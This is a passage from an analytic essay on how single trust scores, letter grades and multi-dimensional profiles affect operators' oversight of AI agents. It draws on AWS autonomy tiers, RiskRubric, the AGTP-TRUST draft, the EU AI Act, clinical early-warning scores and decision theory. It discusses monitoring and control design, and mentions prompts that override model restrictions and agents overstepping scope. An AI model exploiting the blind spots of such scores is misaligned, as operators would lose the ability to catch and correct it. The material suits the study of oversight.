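# How Single Trust Scores and Letter Grades Shape Human Oversight of AI Agents

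## How AI agents are scored and what operators do with the score

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, files, accounts or machines. For example, an agent that handles refunds can open the customer's record, work out the amount and send the money, whereas a chatbot might only draft the refund letter. Because an agent's mistakes take effect outside the conversation, organisations often have a person, called the operator, supervise one or more agents. The operator can approve, stop, correct or restrict them. An intervention is any operator action that changes what an agent does.

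AI agents leave long records of every tool call, changed file, error and retry. An operator with a dozen agents has no time to read them all, and companies and non-profit bodies have begun to offer summaries. A trust score is a single number meant to express how far people can rely on an agent. A letter grade divides such a number into a few labelled bands, such as A to F. Both are usually based on a profile, the set of separate measurements used to compute the score. People disagree about whether these summaries help operators intervene at the right moments, and the answer depends partly on what the operator is deciding.

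### Four decisions

The operator, or a security team in a large company, first decides whether to deploy an agent at all. They have days or weeks to decide and can compare products. They want to know how often the agent generally fails at the kind of work it would do, and how badly.

When an agent pauses for approval of a single action, such as deleting an account or paying an invoice, the operator may have only a few seconds to decide. The decision depends mainly on the details of that account or invoice. The agent's average record is relevant but weak evidence, since an agent that is right 99 times in 100 may still have the wrong customer's file open this time.

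To interrupt a run, the operator has to notice trouble without being asked for a decision. Stopping can also do harm, because a half-finished database migration can be worse than either a finished one or none. The operator cuts permissions after the run, when the record is complete. The operator again has time and again judges the agent as a whole, but can remove some permissions and leave others, such as by revoking access to payments while keeping access to the calendar.

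A score that describes an agent over many cases therefore suits deployment and permissions better than it suits approvals and interruptions. A design from Amazon's cloud business reflects some of this. The engineers behind AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* compute a score from 0 to 100 over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy has 25 per cent of the weight, safety, consistency and compliance have 20 per cent each, and efficiency has 15. The score places the agent in one of four tiers:

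| Score | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Read and list only | |
| 41 to 70 | Write as well | Approve high-risk actions |
| 71 to 90 | Execute and modify | Review flagged anomalies |
| 91 to 100 | Everything | Audit afterwards |

In this design, the score determines which approvals an operator is asked for. It also determines the agent's permissions. An agent drops a tier as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its range, but promotion takes a full window of good scores. Deployment and interruption depend on other evidence. A new version fails its release test if it makes a single unauthorised tool call in any adversarial case, however well it does elsewhere. The emergency stop is a rule that blocks every tool call, typically within seconds. AWS also sets a separate minimum for safety, so a bad safety figure demotes an agent even if its other figures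 are excellent.

Operators' decisions affect the score. If they reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety figure cannot exceed 70. The cap works only if operators actually review the proposals, because a team that approves everything out of habit will never trigger it. AWS offers the design as a template and reports no trial of it with operators.

### RiskRubric

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI, built RiskRubric mainly to inform the decision to deploy. The first version, from 2025, rated AI models. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a service that covered more than 40 models and updated its ratings monthly. It tested each model with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a failure. Each model received a one-page report card with a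 grade from A to F and a sub-rating for each of six "pillars".

*RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) illustrates the intended use with a developer who wants to put a new model into a customer chatbot. The security team checks whether the model meets the team's minimums for reliability and privacy. It then adds safeguards where the model is weak, with more monitoring if transparency is low and stricter input checks if crafted prompts can override the model's restrictions. The team bases these decisions on the pillar scores and makes very little use of the overall letter grade.

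A grade for a model does not test the tools, memory and planning loop that an agent adds to it. Catteddu (2026) therefore announced, in *RiskRubric Updates*, a second version of RiskRubric that also covers agents and MCP servers, the programs through which models and agents reach outside tools and data. The new version replaces the Reputation pillar, which mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour, with Excessive Agency, which concerns whether a system stays within its scope and boundaries. It also weights the pillars more evenly. In 2025, Security counted for 25 per cent of the score, Reliability and Privacy for 20 per cent each, Transparency and Safety for 15 per cent each, and Reputation for 5 per cent. Under the 2026 weights, Security counts for 20 per cent and the other five pillars for 16 per cent each.

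The pillars combine into a score from 0 to 100, which is then converted to a letter grade. If the formula is a plain weighted average, losing ten points on Security lowers an agent's overall score by two points, while losing ten on any other pillar lowers it by 1.6. The new version will also adjust the scoring to the type of service, so the effective weights for agents may differ. The pillars are based on attack tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates risk from an attack's impact, likelihood and success rate.

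The 2025 version relied on a single testing engine, or "scanner". Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk will now each run one, and rules will require them to keep their raw test results for audit and disclose when they are scoring their own products. The score will come with a confidence index that depends on how many distinct scanners contributed, since a B from one scanner is weaker evidence than a B from three. But the number of scanners does not measure whether they agree or how accurate they are, so three scanners that all miss the same attack would raise the index as much as three good ones.

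It is unclear whether the new platform is running. The Cloud Security Alliance promised it for the third quarter of 2026 in a press release of 8 June, *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026). The release listed MCP servers as the new coverage but left out agents, which Catteddu had included on the same day. Three days later, Tarre reported in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (2026) that Tumeryk had opened a beta service that assesses systems against the new version. Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for that version. By August the CSAI Foundation, the Alliance's AI safety arm, was advertising RiskRubric.ai for scanning both models and agents. No announcement of the finished platform seems to have followed by early December.

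### AGTP-TRUST

A monthly report card can inform a purchase, but it is too slow for an agent whose behaviour changes during the day. AGTP-TRUST, set out in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), proposes a score that accompanies an agent while it works and that other software reads automatically. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. It is one individual's draft and is not a standard. Hood describes it as early work with several placeholders, and the version of 30 October 2026 expires on 3 May 2027.

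Hood models the trust score on consumer credit scores. A lender can use a credit bureau's score without knowing the bureau's formula, and a company's software could likewise consult a signed score for an agent it has never dealt with. The scale runs from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete positive evidence), and 0.5 means there is too little evidence either way. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Hood leaves each organisation to define the other values in its own policy.

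The score is also separate from the agent's tier, which records how firmly someone has verified its identity. An agent with a fully verified identity may score 0.30 because it behaves badly, while one with weaker verification may score 0.85.

Hood's worked example is an agent with a score of 0.78. Its profile has five dimensions:

- Provenance, the strength of the evidence for the agent's identity and origin: 0.95.
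- Attestation, the technical evidence about how the agent's software executed: 0.80.
- Behavioural history, which includes how often the agent overstepped its scope or its budget: 0.70.
- Compliance with governance policy: 0.85.
- Peer reputation, which other agents and outside authorities would supply: no value.

The plain average of the four known values is 0.825, not 0.78. Hood lets an issuer weight and combine the dimensions as it likes, so the two figures can differ. Giving behavioural history 52 per cent of the weight and sharing the rest equally among the other three would produce 0.78, but so would many other formulas. Someone who has only the total cannot tell which measurements lowered it or that one of the five is missing.

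Hood advises issuers against a plain average because it lets strength in any dimension offset weakness in any other. A low value for provenance or attestation should instead dominate the total. Issuers that combine several dimensions should also publish them individually, but the composite remains authoritative for automatic decisions unless the recipient applies its own weights.

Scores go stale, and Hood handles this with a timestamp and a set of recommended age limits:

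| Operation | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading and looking things up | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Changing something outside the agent | 5 minutes |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

The issuer in the example computed the 0.78 at 14:30 UTC on 15 April 2026. At 14:32, the score would still be recent enough for a change to a customer's record but too old for a purchase. These limits are advisory, and they do not quite fit Hood's advice that issuers refresh scores at least every five minutes for agents that make purchases. A score refreshed every five minutes would be recent enough for a purchase during only 30 seconds of every 300. A recent timestamp also does not show that the underlying evidence is recent, because it records only when the issuer calculated the score.

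Hood sets no passing score. In one common pattern in the draft, the recipient accepts every request from agents that score above a threshold and sends requests from agents below it to a human. With a threshold of 0.75, nobody would review the example agent's requests. With a threshold of 0.80, an operator would receive all of them, whether trivial or dangerous. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which requests the operator sees, and makes that choice agent by agent, even though approval applies to single actions. In other patterns, the recipient may honour a narrower range of powers for an agent with a low score, or refuse to let other agents delegate work to it.

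### What European law requires

RiskRubric and AGTP-TRUST are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used for hiring, judging creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. The requirement applies to agents only when their use puts them in that class.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to decide not to use it in a given situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must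 also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

Most of the four decisions have a counterpart here, but trust scores are not mentioned. A dashboard with one grade and a stop button would let the operator interrupt the system, but the grade alone seems unlikely to help anyone understand the system's limits. The passage on automation bias concerns the system's output, but an operator can rely just as heavily on a score about the system, which is a second automated judgement.

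Under the 2024 timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety certification. These dates may not hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

### Where the positions part

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. People miss problems that the cue did not flag, or follow the cue when it is wrong, and psychologists have produced both errors in experiments. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to warnings when there are many and most are false or trivial. An operator who receives every request from the 0.78 agent is at risk of it.

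The base rate is how often an event occurs among all cases, before taking any warning into account. If one action in a thousand does harm, the base rate is 0.1 per cent, and even a fairly accurate detector may raise more false alarms than true ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent happen. A trust score of 0.78 looks like a probability but isn't one, because Hood doesn't tie it to any rate of success. Nobody can check the calibration of such a score, or of a letter grade such as B, until the issuer states which event it is meant to predict.

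People who think a single grade is enough argue that busy operators will act on a clear signal and ignore a complicated one. Critics argue that a single grade is misleading because an average hides tail risk (rare failures that cause very large harm) and because a good grade encourages people to stop checking. Others would keep the grade as a starting point, as long as operators can see the details behind it when a decision depends on them.

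Much of this disagreement is about facts:

- Do people check an agent's work less once they have seen a good score?
- Do operators use extra detail, or does it become one more stream of warnings that they learn to dismiss?
- When companies know that a grade is coming, do they improve their products or only their grades?
- How serious a failure can a good average conceal?
- Can a grade that serves well for choosing an agent also serve an operator who has ten seconds to approve a payment?

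## The case for one grade

The strongest case for a single grade combines three arguments. Formulas weigh evidence more consistently than people do, a single number can alert a person to a problem in time, and coarse grades can lead more companies to submit their products for grading. These arguments rest on different premises and support different kinds of grade.

### Formulas and unaided judgement

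An operator who reads an agent's profile has to combine its measurements, and may weigh them differently from one agent to the next. A formula applies the same weights to every agent, so it should predict better than the operator, provided that the measurements are sound, that there is a definite outcome to predict, and that it is known whether a higher value on each measurement predicts a better or worse outcome.

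Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared people's predictions with those of very crude formulas, which put each measurement on a common scale and add them with equal weights. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the outcomes in five studies; 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column gives results for formulas with weights calculated from past cases and then tested on new ones.

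| Outcome to predict | People | Equal weights | Calculated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | |

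The equal-weight formula did better than people in all five studies, and even better than the calculated weights in three of the four studies that had them. The result for professors' ratings is less secure, because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's judgements with later ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Those ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a formula using the doctors' own codings did predict survival. In another, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly.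 The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, found a smaller advantage for formulas, which were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. In the remaining studies neither had a large advantage, so a formula is a good default but will often do no better than a competent person.

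The research also suggests that designers of trust scores can worry less about the exact weights. If two measurements are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double. The Cloud Security Alliance's new weights for RiskRubric may therefore have changed few rankings. But this holds only when the measurements are not negatively correlated. AWS's score, for example, includes both safety and efficiency. An agent that often stops to ask permission might score well on safety and badly on efficiency, so the choice of weights could decide whether it ranks above another agent.

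In all of these comparisons, researchers could later check the predictions against an outcome, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. A trust score often has no such outcome. Hood's draft, for example, doesn't specify one, so nobody can test whether the score predicts better than an operator would.

Dawes thought that equal weights could help even without a measurable outcome, as long as people knew which qualities mattered and in which direction. When Denver's police wanted a new bullet in 1974, the two sides argued about particular bullets and could not agree. Researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, had ballistics experts rate the candidates on each aim, and gave the aims equal weight. The city council accepted the result, a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the one in use. A company could choose a trust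 formula in the same way, but the score would then reflect the company's priorities rather than a tested forecast of failure.

The outcome also has to be stable. A new underlying model or new tools can change how an agent fails, and its old record may then be a poor guide to its future behaviour, even if the formula summarises that record well.

This argument applies best to deployment and permissions. It is much weaker for approvals, because Dawes's claim concerns people and formulas that use the same coded information. An operator reviewing an invoice can see details that the agent's trust score leaves out. A formula that scored the invoice itself could help, but operators might not accept it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever outperformed it.

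### A score that calls for help

Deciding when to interrupt an agent is much like a problem on hospital wards, where a few nurses look after many patients and have to notice when one is getting worse. Most British hospitals use a single number for this, the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version, NEWS2. The approach assumes that measurable signs change before serious harm occurs, that staff respond to high scores, and that their response helps.

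Staff measure six vital signs, note whether the patient needs extra oxygen, and give points for each. The usual points, from the College's chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), are these:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
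| Air or extra oxygen | Air | | Oxygen | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient with a total of 0 needs a check at least every 12 hours. At 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. At 5 or 6, a clinician competent in acute illness reviews the patient urgently. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills carries out an emergency assessment.

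Suppose an alert patient breathing ordinary air takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent (1), a systolic blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 95 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). None of these readings is extreme, and a busy nurse might reasonably dismiss any one of them. Together they add up to 6 points, so the nurse has to ask for an urgent review. The main attraction of a total is that it can reveal a problem spread thinly over several measurements.

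A total can also hide a problem that shows up in only one measurement. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal scores just 3. NEWS2 therefore requires an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, when any one vital sign scores 3, whatever the total. The College also tells staff to seek help whenever they are worried about a patient, even if the score is low.

The rule for single readings adds a lot of work and detects few extra serious outcomes. In the original 2012 version, one extreme reading called for the same response as a total of 5. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015) compared this rule with using the total alone. The single-reading rule gave doctors 40 per cent more work and raised the number of serious outcomes detected from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or about one more every 11 days. Patients with a total of 3 from one extreme reading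 had about a quarter of the odds of a serious outcome of patients with a total of 5. The College responded by ranking a single extreme reading below a total of 5, but it still requires the review. A study of a similar score for frail older patients, *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (2025), found that such a rule produced about 14 extra alarms, 13 of them false, for each extra event detected. These figures support using the total alone, although a hospital might still accept many wasted reviews to save one patient.

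NEWS is fairly good at ranking patients by their risk of dying soon. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarised 21 systematic reviews. In a randomly chosen pair of emergency patients, one who died within 24 hours and one who did not, the patient who died had the higher score about 88 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure is 86 per cent for death within 48 hours and 77 per cent for death at any point in the hospital stay. NEWS also did better than 33 other scores in a test, cited by the Royal College of Physicians, on almost 200,000 sets of observations from one British hospital.

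The score does less well with other outcomes and other patients. For patients without a suspected infection, *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (2020) gives figures of only 65 per cent in California and 62 per cent in Illinois for death or transfer to intensive care. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 264 urgent transfers in a 200-bed Norwegian hospital. In the 24 hours before the transfer, 62 per cent of the patients had scored 5 or more and 46 per cent 7 or more. The score missed some conditions much more than others, staying below 5 for 13 of 19 patients with internal bleeding and 13 of 15 with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

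Many other patients in the same hospital had high scores. In a later year, 18 per cent of admissions reached a score of 5 at some point. Torvik and colleagues estimate that staff would have to make more than 12,000 urgent reviews a year to find fewer than 200 of the transfers, which would be likely to teach them to ignore the warning. Some patients also have high scores for days, so staff often learn nothing new from a high score. At most 31 per cent of the transfers followed a recent rise to 5 or more. In its *Additional guidance*, the College now asks staff to escalate when a score of 5 or 6 is new for the patient, unless they have set a different threshold.

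Good predictions do not guarantee better outcomes, and the evidence that early warning scores reduce deaths is weak. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* and found that the odds of death were 21 per cent lower with the score (95 per cent confidence interval, 6 to 34 per cent lower), but they have low certainty in this result. The benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, when other things may also have changed. The benefit was no longer clear when they excluded studies published only as conference abstracts. Neither the one randomised trial, with 69,656 patients in Belgium, nor a comparison of 13 million patients in the UK found a difference in mortality.

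The British result is weaker evidence against scores than its size suggests, because the hospitals without NEWS used other early warning systems. NEWS saved no more lives than those systems, but this is very little evidence about whether any score is better than none. The Belgian trial is stronger evidence against scores because it compared standard care with NEWS plus training and a communication protocol. A 2021 Cochrane review of early warning and rapid response systems also concluded that they may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025) cites that review and argues that staff should respond to individual warning signs instead of a total score.

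Scott and colleagues suggest that the main weakness may be in how staff respond to the warning. Other researchers have found that staff often fail to follow the rules for calling for help, sometimes from fear, deference to seniors or lack of confidence. Mortality fell more in studies that introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with a rapid response team, than in studies of the score alone. None of the studies found that the score worsened the outcomes Scott and colleagues examined.

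For AI agents, NEWS2 mainly supports a score that operators use to decide when to look at a run and perhaps interrupt it. That score has to reflect what the agent is doing now, but AWS's trust score covers an agent's last 50 actions. If its components are simple success rates, one dangerous action lowers the safety figure by two points and the total by only 0.4. A useful warning score might count sudden bursts of deleted files or failed logins, with a separate rule for any single action dangerous enough to need review on its own. Someone would have to show that these signs appear early enough for an operator to act, because agents can do damage much faster than most patients deteriorate.

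The score alone is also not enough to decide what to do about a problem. A nurse who sees a 6 knows to call for help, and the doctor then reads the individual measurements to find out what is wrong. An operator who gets a similar warning would still have to work out whether to stop the agent, correct it or let it finish. NEWS2 offers little support for using a score to approve single actions. It is also a poor model for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because it measures a patient's present condition, not general reliability.

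### How coarse grades can tell buyers more

The arguments from formulas and early warnings both assume that readers of a grade have limited time or make mistakes. In *Coarse Grades*, the economists Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show that rounding can help even perfectly rational readers. They argue that many certifiers measure products precisely but publish only "pass" or "certified" because exact scores discourage companies with middling products from seeking certification.

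In the model, each seller knows the quality of its own product and decides whether to apply for a certificate. Applying costs every seller the same amount. Buyers see the certificate, or its absence, and estimate the product's quality as best they can. Sellers want a high estimate, while the certifier wants the estimates to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose the sellers offer AI agents whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying is as bad for a seller as losing 40 points of estimated quality. If the certificate shows the exact score, only sellers with agents above 80 will apply. A seller whose agent scores 80 ends up with 80 minus 40, or 40, if it applies. If it stays out, it also gets 40, because buyers assume its agent is average for the uncertified group, which runs from 0 to 80. A seller whose agent scores 60 would get only 20 from applying, so it stays out. Buyers therefore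 know the exact quality of the best fifth of agents but cannot tell the other four fifths apart.

Now suppose the certificate shows only "pass" for any agent above 50. Passing agents average 75 and the rest average 25. The seller at 60 gets 35 (75 minus 40) from applying and 25 from staying out, so it applies, as does every other seller above 50. Buyers learn less about the best agents but can now separate the top half from the bottom half.

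A mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, does better still. The certifier gives a plain "pass" to agents scoring from 40 to 80 and publishes exact scores above 80. Agents with a plain pass average 60 and uncertified agents average 20, so the gain from passing just covers the cost of 40.

| Certificate | Share of agents certified | Buyers' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 29 points |
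| Exact score | 20% | 21 points |
| Pass above 50 | 50% | 14 points |
| Pass from 40, exact score above 80 | 60% | 10 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, which the certifier in the model tries to minimise. With pass-fail grading, buyers gain more from the extra participation than they lose from the rounding, but this depends on the cost of applying. If applying cost only 20 points, every agent above 40 would apply for an exact score and the typical error would fall to 7 points, while under pass-fail grading it would still be 14. The honours scheme would again do best, at about 4 points.

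Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, whenever certification is voluntary and has a cost, some coarse scheme is more informative than exact scores. They also prove that the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honours. A scale from A to F is neither, so the model is hard to use in defence of letter grades. An honours scheme also gives the most detail about the best agents, whereas a security team may care more about the difference between mediocre and dangerous ones. The model doesn't account for this because it treats a ten-point error as equally bad anywhere on the scale.

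In *Coarse Information Design*, Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023) conclude that a rating with only a few grades should have its narrowest grades where cases are common and where better information would improve decisions most. A company deciding whether an agent is safe enough for payments would therefore want narrow grades around the level of safety that payments require. A company that wants an agent to summarise documents might want them elsewhere, so no single set of grades would be best for both.

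Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument depends on sellers being free to refuse grading, and real labels seem to fit it. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries for which they found data, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances shows actual energy use. The model also assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly. RiskRubric's plan for a confidence index suggests that this is unrealistic for AI agents.

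The argument could therefore justify coarse certificates for deployment, if vendors have to apply for them and could refuse. It does not justify coarse grades when a company scores its own agents, as in AWS's design, or when a city requires every restaurant to be graded. Once every agent or restaurant has an exact score, replacing it with a band can only remove information, according to Blackwell's theorem in statistics. Approvals, interruptions and permission changes all concern agents that the operator already runs, which cannot opt out of being measured.

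## The case against one grade

Blackwell's theorem applies to calculating a trust score as well as to dividing it into bands. A scoring formula takes an agent's profile, say four measurements between 0 and 1, and returns one number. The formula is many-to-one, meaning that many profiles share the same score. Under a plain average, a score of 0.80 could belong to an agent with 0.80 on everything or to one with three excellent measurements and one terrible one. Letters merge even more profiles, since a B might cover everything from 0.80 to 0.89.

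### What an ideal operator loses

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares sources of evidence by the decisions people can make with them. One source is at least as informative as another if people using it can do at least as well in every possible decision. Blackwell showed that this is true whenever the second source is what statisticians now call a garbling of the first. A garbling is a version that someone could produce from the original by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing anything more about the truth.

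An operator who has the profile behind a score can always calculate the score and do whatever they would have done with it alone. The profile therefore cannot make an ideal operator's decisions worse on average. The converse, which Blackwell proved for problems with two possible states in 1951 and more generally in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), implies that if nobody could reconstruct the profile from the score, the profile is strictly better for at least one decision.

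Numbers from QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* can illustrate this. Suppose half of all agents are unsafe, and a test rates each agent as low, medium or high risk. Safe agents get these results 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and unsafe agents 10, 30 and 60 per cent. An agent with a high-risk result has an 86 per cent chance of being unsafe. Suppose the tester instead publishes only "good" or "bad" and tosses a coin to grade each medium result. An agent graded "bad" has only a 75 per cent chance of being unsafe. An operator who suspends agents only when at least 80 per cent sure they are unsafe would suspend an agent with a high-risk result, but not one known only to be "bad".

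### Operators who make mistakes

Blackwell's guarantee assumes that people draw the right conclusion from each report and then choose the best action. Operators are often hurried, and some follow fixed rules. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, show that more informative data can lead to worse decisions when people follow a rule that is not the best response to the evidence. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, examines people who distort the correct conclusion in a consistent way. Within that class, only people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can be sure that more information will never hurt them and will sometimes help.

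Whitmeyer's examples can be restated as a decision about whether to give an agent access to payments. The operator gains 20 if the agent is trustworthy and loses 30 if it is not, so access is worthwhile only when the chance that the agent is trustworthy exceeds 60 per cent. The operator initially puts that chance at 50 per cent and would refuse access without further evidence.

Some operators overreact to favourable reports. Suppose a report should raise the operator's estimate to 56 per cent, but the operator raises it to 63 per cent and grants access. Each such decision loses about 1.9 on average, and the operator would have done better with no report.

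Other operators underreact, and they can benefit from a coarser grade. Suppose an operator moves only half as far as the evidence justifies. With a pass-fail report, an agent that fails is certainly untrustworthy and one that passes has a 75 per cent chance of being trustworthy. After a pass, the operator raises their estimate from 50 per cent to only 62.5 per cent, but still correctly grants access. A finer report divides the passing agents equally into "fair", with a 62.5 per cent chance of being trustworthy, and "good", with an 87.5 per cent chance. Granting access to both groups would be right, but the operator now puts the fair agents at only 56 per cent and refuses them. The average gain is 5.0 with the coarse report and 4.6 with the finer one.

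So a grade can improve a fallible operator's decisions. In this example, however, fair and good agents call for the same action, and an ideal operator would gain 5.0 with either report, so merging the two groups loses nothing that matters to the decision. The example does not support a grade that merges agents needing different treatment.

Under this reply, the detail is still useful to anyone who can interpret it, such as an auditor with more time or a program that applies a tested rule. The reply also depends on which mistakes operators make. The operator who overreacted had received a report with only two possible results, so coarse grades do not prevent every error.

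### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent P scores 0.80 on each of four dimensions, while agent Q scores 0.95 on three of them and 0.35 on safety. Both average 0.80. P fails on 2 per cent of its actions, and each failure costs 50 dollars. Q fails on only 0.1 per cent, but each failure costs 20,000 dollars. An operator can review any action beforehand for 5 dollars, and a review catches every failure.

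An unreviewed action loses an average of 1 dollar when P takes it and 20 dollars when Q does, so a 5-dollar review is worthwhile only for Q. If the two agents take equal numbers of actions and the operator sees only the grade, an unreviewed action loses 10.50 dollars on average, so the best policy is to review everything.

| Operator sees | Best policy | Cost per action by P | Cost per action by Q | Average |
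|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | Review everything | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Profile | Review only Q | $1 | $5 | $3 |

The profile saves 2 dollars per action and halves the number of reviews, assuming the operator knows from past cases how much failures tend to cost at a safety figure of 0.35.

With a different mix of actions, the operator who sees only the grade makes the opposite mistake. If Q takes only one action in ten, an unreviewed action loses 2.90 dollars on average, so this operator reviews nothing and catches none of Q's failures. An operator with the profile would still review Q and pay 1.40 dollars per action. But the profile isn't always worth having. If Q's failures cost 4,000 dollars, its unreviewed actions would lose 4 dollars on average, and neither operator would review anything.

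A defender of single scores could replace the average with expected loss per action. At 1 dollar for P and 20 for Q, this would show the operator which agent to review, but it doesn't work for every decision. An agent that fails once in 20,000 actions, at a cost of 20,000 dollars, also has an expected loss of 1 dollar per action. A large company might treat that agent just like P, but a small business that could not survive a single failure should not. Expected loss also doesn't identify which permission to remove.

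It is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. Over 50 actions, the window in AWS's design, Q would have no failures about 95 per cent of the time, and P only 36 per cent. A score based on recent success rates would therefore usually rank Q, the more dangerous agent, higher.

### Averaging, multiplying and taking the lowest value

Designers can keep a single score but combine the dimensions differently. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of national performance, treats this as a choice about how far strength in one area should make up for weakness in another. In an average, the weights determine how much strength is needed to offset a given weakness. With equal weights, Q's lead of 0.15 over P on each of the other three dimensions exactly offsets its 0.45 shortfall in safety. A heavier weight on safety would increase the lead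 needed, but enough strength elsewhere could still make up for the shortfall.

The same thing happens with real indices. In the Handbook's example of a technology index, Finland and Japan had similar overall scores of 74 and 70. But Finland scored 19 for patents and 86 for the internet, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 21 for the internet.

Multiplying the values makes weaknesses harder to offset. The usual method is the geometric mean, which takes a root of the product to return it to the original scale (the fourth root for four dimensions). A third method uses the lowest value as the score. The table compares the three methods for P, Q and two other agents.

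| Agent | Safety | Other three dimensions | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.95 each | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.41 | 1.00 each | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| S | 0.35 | 0.35 each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The geometric mean separates P from Q, though by only six points, and it gives P and R the same score even though R is much less safe. It also gives a vendor more reason than the average does to improve an agent's weakest dimension. If Q improves by 0.05 on any one dimension, its average rises by 0.0125. Its geometric mean rises by about 0.025 if the improvement is in safety, its weakest dimension, and by only 0.010 if it is elsewhere.

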